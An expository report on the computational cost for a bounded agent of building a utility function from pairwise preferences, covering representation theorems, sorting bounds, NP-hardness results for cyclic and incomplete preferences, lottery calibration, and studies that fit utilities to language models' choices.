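# How hard it is for a bounded agent to build a utility function from its preferences

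## Preferences, utility functions and agents with limited resources

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers usually start with the agent's preferences between pairs of outcomes and prove that a suitable utility function exists whenever those preferences are orderly enough. The proofs take the preferences between every pair as given. A bounded agent, which has limited time, memory and information for making its choices, has to work out which of two outcomes it prefers. It can make only so many of these comparisons, and the utility function may have more values than the agent could ever write down. Proving that a utility function exists therefore doesn't give the agent one it can use, and the amount of further work needed varies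 enormously from case to case.

### Preference relations and utility representations

A preference relation ranks options in pairs. The notation x ≿ y means that x is at least as good as y. If x ≿ y but not y ≿ x, the agent strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written x ∼ y. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe the relation as a set of answers to a questionnaire that covers every pair of options and allows three replies: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I find them equally desirable. The relation consists of the answers the agent would give, even if it has never seen such a questionnaire.

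A preference relation is rational if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any x and y, either x ≿ y or y ≿ x (or both). Transitivity means that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. Either condition can fail for ordinary reasons. A parent who ranks one holiday above another only when all her children agree has incomplete preferences if two of them disagree. An agent that settles each pair by a majority of three criteria can end up preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. People can also give inconsistent answers when they compare one pair at a time. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 questions about nine holiday packages to some 1,300 people online, and only 15% of them gave fully transitive answers. About a quarter were inconsistent over three packages, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The representation theorems concern agents whose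 preferences are already rational, but even for these agents, the resources needed to build a utility function are a problem.

A utility representation of a preference relation is a function u such that x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). If a commuter prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking, then u(train) = 3, u(bus) = 2, u(walk) = 1 represents her preferences. So do the values 100, 2 and −5, because any change that keeps the numbers in the same order gives another representation. Economists call utility defined only up to such changes ordinal utility. The size of the gap between 100 and 2 has no meaning, because her preferences only rank the options.

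### When a utility function exists

If the number of outcomes is finite, a rational preference relation always has a utility function, and Osborne and Rubinstein's proof shows how to construct one. The agent assigns 1 to the worst outcomes and removes them, assigns 2 to the worst of the remainder, and continues until none are left. Their example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a visitor who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The procedure takes 2,000 rounds here, but the formula 50r − c + 1, where r is the row and c the column, gives the same numbers in one line. How much work it takes to build a utility function therefore depends a good deal on whether the agent can find a short description of it.

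The result also holds for countable sets, whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, proves it by numbering the outcomes one at a time. If the agent is indifferent between a new outcome and an earlier one, the new outcome takes the same number. Otherwise it belongs above all the earlier ones, below them all, or between two neighbours, and there is always a free number in the right place, so the earlier numbers never have to change.

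Uncountable sets, such as the points on a line or in a plane, need an extra condition. A rational preference relation on such a set has a utility function if and only if the set has a countable subset Z such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≿ z ≿ y. For an agent that simply wants more of some quantity, Z can be the rational numbers (the fractions). The theorem is usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954, though Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, also credits Garrett Birkhoff (1948).

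The condition requires z to lie only weakly between x and y, so z can be ranked equal to either one. Some texts require z to lie strictly between them, but Dean points out that this stronger requirement is sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to exist. The commuter has a utility function even though no option lies strictly between the train and the bus. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) distinguishes the two versions by calling a set "Debreu dense" when it meets the weak one.

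Z yields a function u as follows. Its members z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on get the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and u(x) is the total weight of the members strictly worse than x plus half the total weight of those indifferent to x. Whenever x ≻ y, the member of Z that lies between them adds more to u(x) than to u(y), and no other member adds less, so u(x) is higher. But finding the exact value of u(x) may require comparing x with infinitely many members of Z. After comparing x with the first k members, the agent knows u(x) only to within 1/2ᵏ.

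Lexicographic preferences are the standard case in which Debreu's condition fails. For example, if the outcomes are the points (x₁, x₂) of the unit square, an agent with these preferences ranks them by x₁ and uses x₂ only to break ties. This relation is complete and transitive, and therefore rational, but it has no utility function.

Suppose some u did represent it. For each number a between 0 and 1, the agent strictly prefers (a, 1) to (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0) and there is an interval between the two values. Now take any b greater than a. The first coordinate decides, so the agent prefers (b, 0) to (a, 1). The whole interval for b therefore lies above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so each a would have its own rational number. But there are uncountably many values of a and only countably many rational numbers.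 In Debreu's terms, any z that lies between (a, 1) and (a, 0) must have a as its first coordinate, so Z would have to contain a separate point for every a.

Continuity is often easier to check than Debreu's condition. Preferences are continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, every option close enough to x is better than every option close enough to y. Debreu proved that continuous rational preferences on the plane, and on a wide range of other spaces, have a continuous utility function. Lexicographic preferences are not continuous. For example, the point (0.5, 0.2) is better than (0.5, 0.1), but any increase in the first coordinate of the worse point, however small, reverses the ranking.

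The lexicographic agent can still choose easily, by comparing one number and, if there is a tie, another. Mandler concludes that the existence of a utility function is a poor test of how easy preferences are to represent or to act on. He proposes counting the yes-or-no criteria that an agent would need if it applied them in a fixed order and chose by the first one that separates two options. Ten such criteria are enough to rank 1,024 levels of desirability, which form 523,776 pairs. On a countable set, every rational preference relation has a utility function, so the existence test cannot distinguish easy cases from hard ones. However, Mandler assumes that agents start with the right criteria, so his count leaves out the work of discovering them.

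### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Most real choices have uncertain results. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Even two outcomes give uncountably many lotteries, one for each value of p. A preference relation over lotteries is rational in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern if it satisfies four axioms. This report states the last two as *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014) does.

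- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, so A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above 0 and up to 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle, so B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C for some p between 0 and 1.

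Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate in experiments. Continuity rules out lexicographic priorities. For example, an agent that ranks lotteries first by the probability of death, and considers money only to break ties, violates continuity because no sum of money would make it accept even a tiny risk of death.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The proof assigns a utility to each outcome by finding the mixture of a best and a worst outcome that the agent likes exactly as much. If the commuter is indifferent between the bus and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the train and a 0.3 chance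 of walking, then on a scale where the train has utility 1 and walking has utility 0, the bus has utility 0.7. She therefore prefers the bus to an even chance of the train or a walk, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If u works, the functions that also work are exactly those of the form au + b, with a positive. This is cardinal utility, and it fixes the ratios of differences between utilities. The two sets of numbers for the commuter are therefore no longer interchangeable. With 3, 2 and 1, the bus is as good as a gamble with an even chance of the train or a walk. With 100, 2 and −5, it is only as good as a gamble with a 1 in 15 chance of the train and a walk otherwise.

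### What the theorem leaves unsaid about the agent

An agent that meets the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, but it need not store the utility function or calculate with it. Osborne and Rubinstein likewise note that, under certainty, an individual's preferences can be derived from a utility function, but she need not derive them that way. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, treats maximising expected utility as a standard only for acts, not for the process behind them. An agent that follows habits, plans or orders may meet that standard.

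Philosophers disagree about what else representation theorems show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* discuss Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. According to the notes, the derived functions need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but a match is the best explanation of preferences that fit the axioms. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg deny that the theorems can either define utilities or justify maximising expected utility.

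The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes between theories that take utility as basic and derive preferences from it, and theories that take preferences as basic and derive utility from them. This distinction affects how hard the task is, because an agent needs to build a utility function only if it doesn't already have one it can consult. It must then extract the function from its preferences, one comparison at a time.

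### Four questions and a measure of cost

Saying that an agent "has" a utility function blurs four questions: (1) whether a utility function exists for its preferences, (2) whether the agent can compute the function's values, and with what resources, (3) whether it can use the function to choose quickly, and (4) whether it can choose well without the function. The first question concerns representability. The second covers both computability, which is whether some algorithm can calculate the values to any desired precision, however long it takes, and tractability, which is whether the values can be calculated in an acceptable time.

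Whether an agent has a utility function, whether that function can be computed and how hard it is for the agent to choose are largely independent questions. The lexicographic agent has no utility function but chooses in a moment. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms a utility function exists, but MacIver objects in *A round-tripping problem with expected utility theory* that the theorem gives no way to compute it exactly. He paraphrases its starting point as "first assume you're omniscient". For some preference orderings, no algorithm can compute the utility function. In chess, a player who cares only about the result knows all three values of their utility function, but still finds it hard to choose the best move. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, so two ideal players would agree on the result before the first move, but real players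 can't work it out in advance.

*Bounded Rationality* supports choosing without a utility function by arguing that calculation can be the wrong choice even by the standard of expected utility. An agent might have to choose between turning left, turning right, and sitting down to work out which turn is better. If working it out takes time or effort, one of the two turns generally has higher expected utility than sitting down. The agent still does not know which turn that is, so it still has a use for habits and rules of thumb that are right often enough.

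A simple model of cost is enough for most of what follows:

total cost = number of comparisons × cost of each comparison

A comparison is a single check of the preference relation to find which of two options is better. If some comparisons take more resources than others, the second factor is the average per comparison. The product leaves out bookkeeping, such as storing the results, which usually takes fewer resources than the comparisons.

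The number of comparisons can become unmanageable even if each one is easy, and a single comparison can be too hard even if there are few. Nine holiday packages make 36 pairs, and Osborne and Rubinstein already call their questionnaire long and exhausting; ninety packages would make 4,005. An agent that can rely on transitivity may skip many of these comparisons, but the number of outcomes also grows quickly. Fifty yes-or-no features, a number that *Bounded Rationality* calls absurdly small, combine into 1,125,899,906,842,624 different outcomes. A single comparison can take a lot of work even when the agent's tastes are clear. The same chapter gives the example of an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone would prefer to have the money, but it takes arithmetic to see that "181 and 457" is a better answer than some other pair of numbers.

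### Polynomial time, reduction and NP-hardness

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the problem's description. At n = 100, an algorithm with n³ steps takes a thousandth of a second on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. An algorithm with 2ⁿ steps would take the same machine about 40 trillion years. To show that a problem is hard, computer scientists use a reduction, which is a quick way to translate every case of one problem into a case of another so that the answer to the second gives the answer to the first. For example, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up exactly to a given target can be reduced to a shopper's problem of finding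 the best basket within a budget. Each number becomes an item with that number as both its price and its utility, and the target becomes the budget. The best affordable basket has a utility equal to the target exactly when some of the numbers add up to it. A shopper who could always find the best basket quickly could therefore solve every such number problem quickly, so the shopper's problem is at least as hard as the number problem.

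The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a solution that can be checked in polynomial time. The number puzzle is in NP because one can check a proposed selection by adding it up. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. The number puzzle is NP-hard, and since it reduces to the shopper's problem, the shopper's problem is NP-hard too. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this has not been proved. NP-hardness concerns solving every case exactly. Many shopping lists are easy, and an agent that will accept a nearly best option can sometimes find one quickly.

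## Ranking outcomes by pairwise comparison

An agent with rational preferences over n outcomes can build an ordinal utility function by sorting the outcomes from worst to best and then numbering them in order, giving the same number to outcomes between which it is indifferent. The numbering needs no further comparisons, so the total number of comparisons depends only on the sorting.

### Sorting and numbering

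The number of comparisons depends heavily on the sorting method. In Osborne and Rubinstein's procedure, the agent finds the worst outcomes, removes them and repeats. If it searches the remaining outcomes from scratch in every round, this takes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 1,999,000 for the 2,000 cinema seats. Merge sort, a standard algorithm, needs at most 19,953.

Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones. To merge two lists, the agent compares the worst outcome left in one with the worst outcome left in the other, moves the worse of the two to the end of a new list, and continues until one list is empty. Suppose there are eight outcomes. The agent first compares them in four pairs, which takes 4 comparisons. It then merges the pairs into two lists of four, which takes at most 3 comparisons per merge and so at most 6 in all. The final merge takes at most 7, for a total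 of at most 17. For n outcomes, the maximum is

n⌈log₂ n⌉ − 2^⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1

where log₂ n is the power of 2 that equals n, and the brackets mean rounding up. Dean's procedure, which adds outcomes one at a time, has the same maximum if the agent places each new outcome by comparing it with the middle of the sorted list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on.

No method needs far fewer comparisons than merge sort in the worst case. If the agent is never indifferent, each comparison has two possible results, so q comparisons can distinguish at most 2^q rankings. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings of n outcomes, so every method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For example, eight outcomes have 40,320 possible rankings, and 15 comparisons can distinguish at most 32,768 of them. Every method therefore needs at least 16 comparisons in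 the worst case, and merge sort needs at most 17.

These numbers are modest, at roughly log₂ n comparisons per outcome, but n can be huge. Twenty yes-or-no features combine into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes. In the worst case, any method needs at least about 19.5 million comparisons to rank them, and merge sort needs at most about 19.9 million. An agent that made one comparison every second, without a break, would take more than seven months, or about 1.7 billion years with fifty features. These estimates assume that the agent knows nothing about its preferences except the answers to individual comparisons. The cinema visitor's formula makes sorting unnecessary, and preferences over many features sometimes have a similarly short description.

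### Picking the best available option

An agent can find the best of m available options without ranking them. It can compare the first two, keep the better one, compare that with the third, and so on, which takes m − 1 comparisons. No method can guarantee the best option with fewer, because the agent has to eliminate m − 1 options and each comparison eliminates at most one. The agent may never learn how the rejected options compare with one another, and it learns nothing about outcomes that weren't available.

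Suppose the agent with twenty features has ten options. It can find the best one with 9 comparisons. If it had already ranked all 1,048,576 outcomes, it could look up ten numbers instead and save those 9 comparisons. It would need to make about 2.2 million such decisions, or one a day for 5,900 years, to save as many comparisons as the ranking took. A ranking is more useful when the same few outcomes keep coming up. Ranking 16 lunches takes at most 49 comparisons. If a canteen offers eight of them each day, the ranking saves 7 comparisons a day and makes up for those 49 in a week.

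Choosing this way relies on transitivity. If an agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons. If it compares a and b first, it rejects b, then rejects a in favour of c, even though it prefers b to c.

### Outcomes in an endless list

If the outcomes form an infinite list x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the agent can never finish sorting them. It can still use the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on that gave a utility function under Debreu's condition, this time with the whole list in place of Z:

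u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all k such that x_k is worse than x

The utility u(x) doesn't need to include half-weights for outcomes exactly as good as x. If x ≻ y, then y is on the list, and its weight counts towards u(x) but not u(y).

The agent can approximate u(x) by comparing x with the outcomes in order. Suppose x is better than x₁ and x₃ but not better than x₂. The weights of x₁ and x₃ add up to 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. All the weights after the third add up to 1/8, so u(x) lies between 0.625 and 0.75. As before, m comparisons determine u(x) to within 2⁻ᵐ, so twenty are enough for an error of less than one millionth.

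Even that precision may not be enough for the agent to tell which of two outcomes is better. If y is the thousandth outcome on the list and x is only just better, their utilities may differ by as little as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent might need a thousand comparisons for each outcome to detect the difference, although it could find out which is better by comparing x with y directly. Dean's procedure avoids tiny uncertainties by giving each outcome an exact number as it arrives, but the agent must first place all the earlier outcomes. Placing the first thousand can take 8,977 comparisons.

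### Noisy answers

These counts assume that the agent answers every comparison correctly. A single error can put an outcome far from its correct place in the ranking. Suppose the final merge of eight outcomes combines the four worst with the four best. If the agent gets the first comparison in that merge wrong, the fifth-worst outcome ends up at the bottom of the ranking.

If the agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 17 comparisons right is only 17%. It can improve its chances by repeating each comparison and going with the majority. With five repetitions, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the chance of getting all 17 results right rises to 86%. This takes 85 comparisons instead of 17. Longer lists need more repetitions because they allow more errors, but the number of repetitions per comparison only has to grow in proportion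 to log n.

Repeating a comparison doesn't help an agent that makes the same mistake each time. Such mistakes can also produce cycles, and then no ranking agrees with all the agent's answers.

### Finding a ranking when preferences are cyclic

Sorting can hide a cycle in an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. It compares a with b and b with c, and merge sort returns the ranking a, b, c. The agent never compares c with a, so it doesn't discover the cycle.

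An agent that does find cycles might look for the ranking that contradicts as few of its comparisons as possible. If it lists the outcomes with the highest-ranked at the top, and draws an arrow for each comparison from the preferred outcome to the other, the ranking contradicts the arrows that point upwards. Deleting those arrows removes every cycle, since all the others point downwards. Conversely, if deleting some set of arrows removes every cycle, the agent can rank the outcomes so that all the remaining arrows point downwards. The best ranking therefore corresponds to the smallest set of arrows whose deletion removes every cycle. Computer scientists call this set a minimum feedback arc set, and Richard Karp proved in 1972 that finding it is NP-hard.

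One proof uses a reduction from the problem of guarding a building, which is known to be NP-hard. The task is to post as few guards as possible at the junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. Each junction v becomes two outcomes, v and v′, with v ≻ v′. Each corridor between junctions v and w adds the comparisons v′ ≻ w and w′ ≻ v, which complete the cycle v ≻ v′ ≻ w ≻ w′ ≻ v.

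Posting a guard at v corresponds to contradicting v ≻ v′, which breaks every cycle that passes through v. If the guards cover every corridor, they break every cycle, because a cycle can only move between junctions along a corridor. Contradicting a corridor comparison such as v′ ≻ w is never better than contradicting w ≻ w′, because any cycle that uses v′ ≻ w must continue with w ≻ w′. The smallest number of contradictions therefore equals the smallest number of guards. An agent that could always find the best ranking quickly could also solve every guarding problem quickly.

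In this proof, the agent hasn't compared many of the pairs of outcomes, but Noga Alon proved in 2006 that the problem remains NP-hard even if the agent has compared every pair. An approximate answer is much easier to find in that case. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra showed that ranking outcomes by their number of wins contradicts at most five times as many comparisons as the best ranking.

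### Least-squares fitting and the Hodge decomposition

A different approach is to give each comparison a margin that measures how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to the other. The margin might depend, for example, on how often the agent picks x over y when it repeats the comparison. The agent then looks for utilities whose differences match the margins as closely as possible, by minimising

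the sum of (u(x) − u(y) − margin of x over y)² over all the pairs it has compared

This is a least-squares problem. Setting the derivative for each outcome to zero gives n linear equations, which a computer can solve in roughly n³ steps. If the agent has compared every pair, u(x) is just the sum of x's margins over all the other outcomes, divided by n.

The result splits the margins into differences in utility and a remainder made up of cycles. This is the Hodge decomposition, which Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye applied to ranking in 2011. The split is unique for any set of margins, and the cyclic part is zero if the utilities fit perfectly.

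Suppose the agent prefers a to b by 1, b to c by 1, and c to a by 4. The utilities are u(a) = (1 − 4)/3 = −1, u(b) = (1 − 1)/3 = 0, and u(c) = (4 − 1)/3 = 1. These utilities imply margins of −1, −1 and 2, which leaves a cyclic remainder of 2 in each comparison. The squares of the original margins add up to 18. The cyclic part of the decomposition accounts for 12 of that, so even the best-fitting utility function describes these preferences poorly.

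The utilities put c first, b second and a third, which contradicts two of the agent's three comparisons. The ranking a, b, c contradicts only one. Least squares penalizes one large contradiction more than two small ones, so it solves a different problem from the minimum feedback arc set, and its speed isn't evidence about whether that problem is hard. It also needs the size of each margin, while a preference relation records only that x ≻ y.

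The agent could instead treat all the outcomes in a cycle as equally good. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) does this in effect when it defines utilities for preferences that may be cyclic or incomplete. Finding the groups of outcomes that cycles connect is fast, but merging the outcomes in each group can destroy most of the ranking. If an agent ranks 1,000 outcomes consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, a single cycle runs through all 1,000 and they all get the same utility, even though overriding that one preference would have preserved the whole ranking.

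### Outcomes the agent cannot compare

Sometimes the agent has no preference between two outcomes and isn't indifferent either. A single utility function can't represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Aryal notes that, by a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn, incomplete preferences can always be extended to a complete ranking. The resulting utility function is consistent with the agent's preferences but adds some that the agent doesn't have.

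A family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences exactly. The agent prefers x to y, or is indifferent between them, if and only if every function in the family gives x at least as high a number as y. A parent who ranks one holiday above another only when all her children agree needs at most one function per child, and may need fewer.

A utility function can give each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single number. Outcome x is then at least as good as y when none of x's numbers is lower than the corresponding number for y. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to build such a function with the shortest possible lists.

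The proof relies on the order dimension of the agent's incomplete preferences, which is the smallest number of complete rankings such that the agent prefers x to y exactly when x is above y in all of them. Numbering the places in each ranking turns it into one part of a utility function, so the function needs no more parts than the order dimension. It also needs no fewer, because each part gives a complete ranking once the agent uses the other parts to break ties. An algorithm that quickly built the utility function with the fewest parts would therefore find the order dimension quickly. But Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1982 that deciding whether the order dimension is at most k is NP-hard for any fixed k of 3 or more.

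Even a rough approximation of the order dimension is intractable in the worst case. Drago and colleagues cite a proof that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to estimate it to within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0. For n ≥ 4 outcomes, the order dimension is at most n/2, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee.

An agent that doesn't insist on the smallest family can build one in polynomial time. Drago and colleagues start with the width of the preferences, w, which is the size of the largest set of outcomes in which no two are comparable. They divide the outcomes into w chains, which are sets in which every pair is comparable. They then extend each chain to a complete ranking of all the outcomes, placing the chain's members above any outcomes they are incomparable with. If two outcomes are incomparable, each ranks above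 the other in the ranking built from its own chain. The w rankings together therefore reproduce the incomplete preferences exactly.

This can give far more functions than necessary. If an agent can't compare any two of ten outcomes, the width is ten, but two functions are enough: one numbers the outcomes from 1 to 10 and the other from 10 to 1. Incompleteness also increases the number of comparisons needed. The agent can't use transitivity to infer that two outcomes are incomparable, so in this example it has to check all 45 pairs. Merge sort would need at most 25 comparisons to rank ten outcomes with complete preferences.

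### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Researchers have applied these ideas to language models, whose answers are often noisy and sometimes cyclic. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They began with random pairs, then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. In the conference version, they report using 2n log₂ n pairs by default, which is about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They assumed that each outcome's utility is normally distributed and fitted the means and variances to the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of the pairs set aside for testing, compared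 with 50.3% when they fitted utilities to random answers.

Critics argue that such choices depend too much on how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues rephrased the questions, translated them into six other languages and changed the option labels, and the utilities remained highly correlated. However, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed the available answers. When GPT-4o had to favour saving lives in one of two countries, it valued lives in different countries unequally, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When it could answer "No preference", it did so for every pair of the 11 countries. In separate surveys of attitudes, Khan and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the answer options often changed models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. The "No preference" result suggests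 that forced choices can make small or unstable differences look like firm preferences, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, because a neutral option might conceal weak preferences.

A separate problem is that choices can form cycles. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether seven models' choices could come from a single ranking with random noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every item, a model that picks x over y and y over z at least half the time should pick x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. The models violated this condition too often for sampling error to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. In a set of moral dilemmas, for example, one model chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, the executive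 rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Some violations are compatible with the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes. But it can't produce a cycle of majority choices, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's answers may come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. Such a mixture can produce cycles, just as a majority vote can be cyclic even when each voter's preferences are transitive. A mixture often predicted the language models' choices better than a single ranking, although one ranking was enough for some models and tasks.

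### Choosing between lotteries with only a ranking

Even a complete, error-free ranking of outcomes leaves many choices between lotteries open, as in the earlier example of the commuter's two sets of numbers. Suppose lottery A gives her an even chance of the train or the bus, and lottery B gives her an 80% chance of the train and a 20% chance of walking. If the train, the bus and walking have utilities of 4, 2 and 0, B is better, with an expected utility of 3.2 against 3 for A. If walking has a utility of −2 instead, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but A is better, by 3 to 2.8. The probabilities and utilities come from an example in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, the workshop version of the paper by Drago, Mussi and Metelli.

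Drago and colleagues also give a test for whether a ranking is enough to compare two lotteries. One lottery is at least as good as another under every utility function that fits the ranking if and only if, for each outcome, the first gives at least as high a probability as the second of that outcome or a better one. The test takes about n steps. In the commuter's case, B gives a higher probability of the train (80% against 50%), but A gives a higher probability of the train or the bus (100% against 80%), so neither lottery passes. To choose between them, she needs to know how much worse walking is than the bus, and she can learn that only by comparing lotteries.

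## Measuring utility against two reference lotteries

To choose between her two lotteries, the commuter can measure the bus against mixtures of the train and walking, as in the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The same method works with any two reference lotteries if one is better than the other. The better one gets a utility of 1 and the worse one gets 0. A few comparisons give a rough utility, but telling two close options apart this way takes many more comparisons than comparing them directly. When researchers have measured people's utilities this way, the results have depended heavily on the form of the question.

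### Calibration by bisection

Call the better reference lottery B and the worse one W. Either can be a single outcome, which counts as a lottery that gives that outcome for certain. For any x that is worse than B and better than W, the agent looks for the probability p at which

x ∼ pB + (1 − p)W

and sets u(x) = p. It can find p by bisection, which halves the range of possible values with each comparison:

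1. Start with the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compare x with the mixture whose p is the midpoint of the range.
3. If x is better, keep the upper half of the range. If the mixture is better, keep the lower half. If they are equally good, stop.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the range is narrow enough.

Suppose B is the train and W is walking, and the commuter doesn't yet know that the bus has a utility of 0.7. She prefers the bus to an even chance of the train or a walk, so the utility of the bus is above 0.5. She prefers a 75% chance of the train to the bus, so its utility is below 0.75. She then prefers the bus to a 62.5% chance of the train, and to a 68.75% chance. After these four comparisons, she knows that the utility of the bus is between 0.6875 and 0.75.

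The search works because a mixture always gets better as the chance of B rises, which follows from the independence axiom. Let M be the mixture with chance p of B, and let q be smaller than p. M is better than W, because it is W with part replaced by the better lottery B. The mixture with chance q of B gives M with probability q/p and W otherwise, so it is M with part replaced by W, which makes it worse than M.

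Belavkin's version of the continuity axiom guarantees that some p makes x exactly as good as the mixture. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare include another version, under which, if B ≻ x ≻ W, at least one mixture with some chance of each is better than x and at least one is worse. This version also implies that such a p exists. Bisection closes in on a single probability, p\*. If the mixture at p\* were better than x, the agent could replace a little of it with W and still have something better than x, so some mixture with a chance of B below p\* would also be better than x. But the search approached p\* from below through mixtures that were no better than x, so the mixture at p\* can't be better than x. By the same argument, it can't be worse.

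### From outcomes to lotteries

Once the agent has measured each outcome, it can compare any two lotteries by turning them into mixtures of B and W. One of the commuter's lotteries gives her an even chance of the train or the bus. She is indifferent between the bus and a 70% chance of the train, so by independence she can replace the bus with that chance. The lottery then gives her the train with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and a walk otherwise. She prefers it to her other lottery, which gives her the train with probability 0.8 and a walk otherwise. For any lottery, the final probability of B equals the expected utility.

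She doesn't need the exact utility of the bus to make this choice. The first lottery is better whenever the bus has a utility above 0.6, and she knows that after three comparisons. She could have settled it with one, by comparing the bus with a 60% chance of the train.

Calibration is more useful when an agent faces many lotteries over the same outcomes. With 100 outcomes, the agent can find every utility to within a thousandth by making ten comparisons per outcome, or 1,000 in total. An expected utility is a weighted average of these utilities, so its error is no larger than the largest error among them. The agent can then correctly order any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes without further comparisons, if their expected utilities differ by more than two thousandths.

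### Outcomes beyond the reference lotteries

An outcome may be better than B or worse than W. The agent can still measure it by finding a mixture of the best and worst of the three that is as good as the middle one.

If x is better than B, the agent looks for the p at which B ∼ px + (1 − p)W. The utility of B is 1 and that of W is 0, so 1 = p × u(x), which gives

u(x) = 1/p

For example, if the commuter finds the train exactly as good as an 80% chance of a taxi and a 20% chance of a walk, the taxi has a utility of 1/0.8 = 1.25.

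If x is worse than W, the agent looks for the p at which W ∼ pB + (1 − p)x. Now 0 = p + (1 − p) × u(x), so

u(x) = −p/(1 − p)

If walking is exactly as good as a 60% chance of the train and a 40% chance of cycling through hail, then cycling through hail has a utility of −0.6/0.4 = −1.5.

These formulas can magnify errors. An outcome with a utility of 1,000 has p = 0.001, and lowering p by one millionth raises the calculated utility by about 1. Finding the utility to within 1 therefore takes about 20 comparisons. If the agent had used that outcome as its better reference lottery, it could have measured anything between that outcome and W to the same accuracy with ten comparisons. Using reference lotteries that are far apart avoids this problem, but comparing everyday options with something so remote may itself take a lot of effort.

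### How many comparisons precision takes

For an outcome between B and W, k comparisons give a range of width 2⁻ᵏ, as they did for outcomes in an endless list.

To find out which of two options is better, the agent can measure both until their ranges no longer overlap. If the utilities of the options differ by D and the reference lotteries are R apart, this takes at most about

log₂(R/D) comparisons for each option

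If D is one millionth of R, the agent needs about 20 comparisons for each option, or 40 in all, whereas comparing the two options directly takes one. The agent can stop as soon as the ranges for the two utilities separate, which happens after the first comparison for each option if one utility is just below 0.5 and the other just above. But if the pair is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, stopping early saves only about one comparison per option on average.

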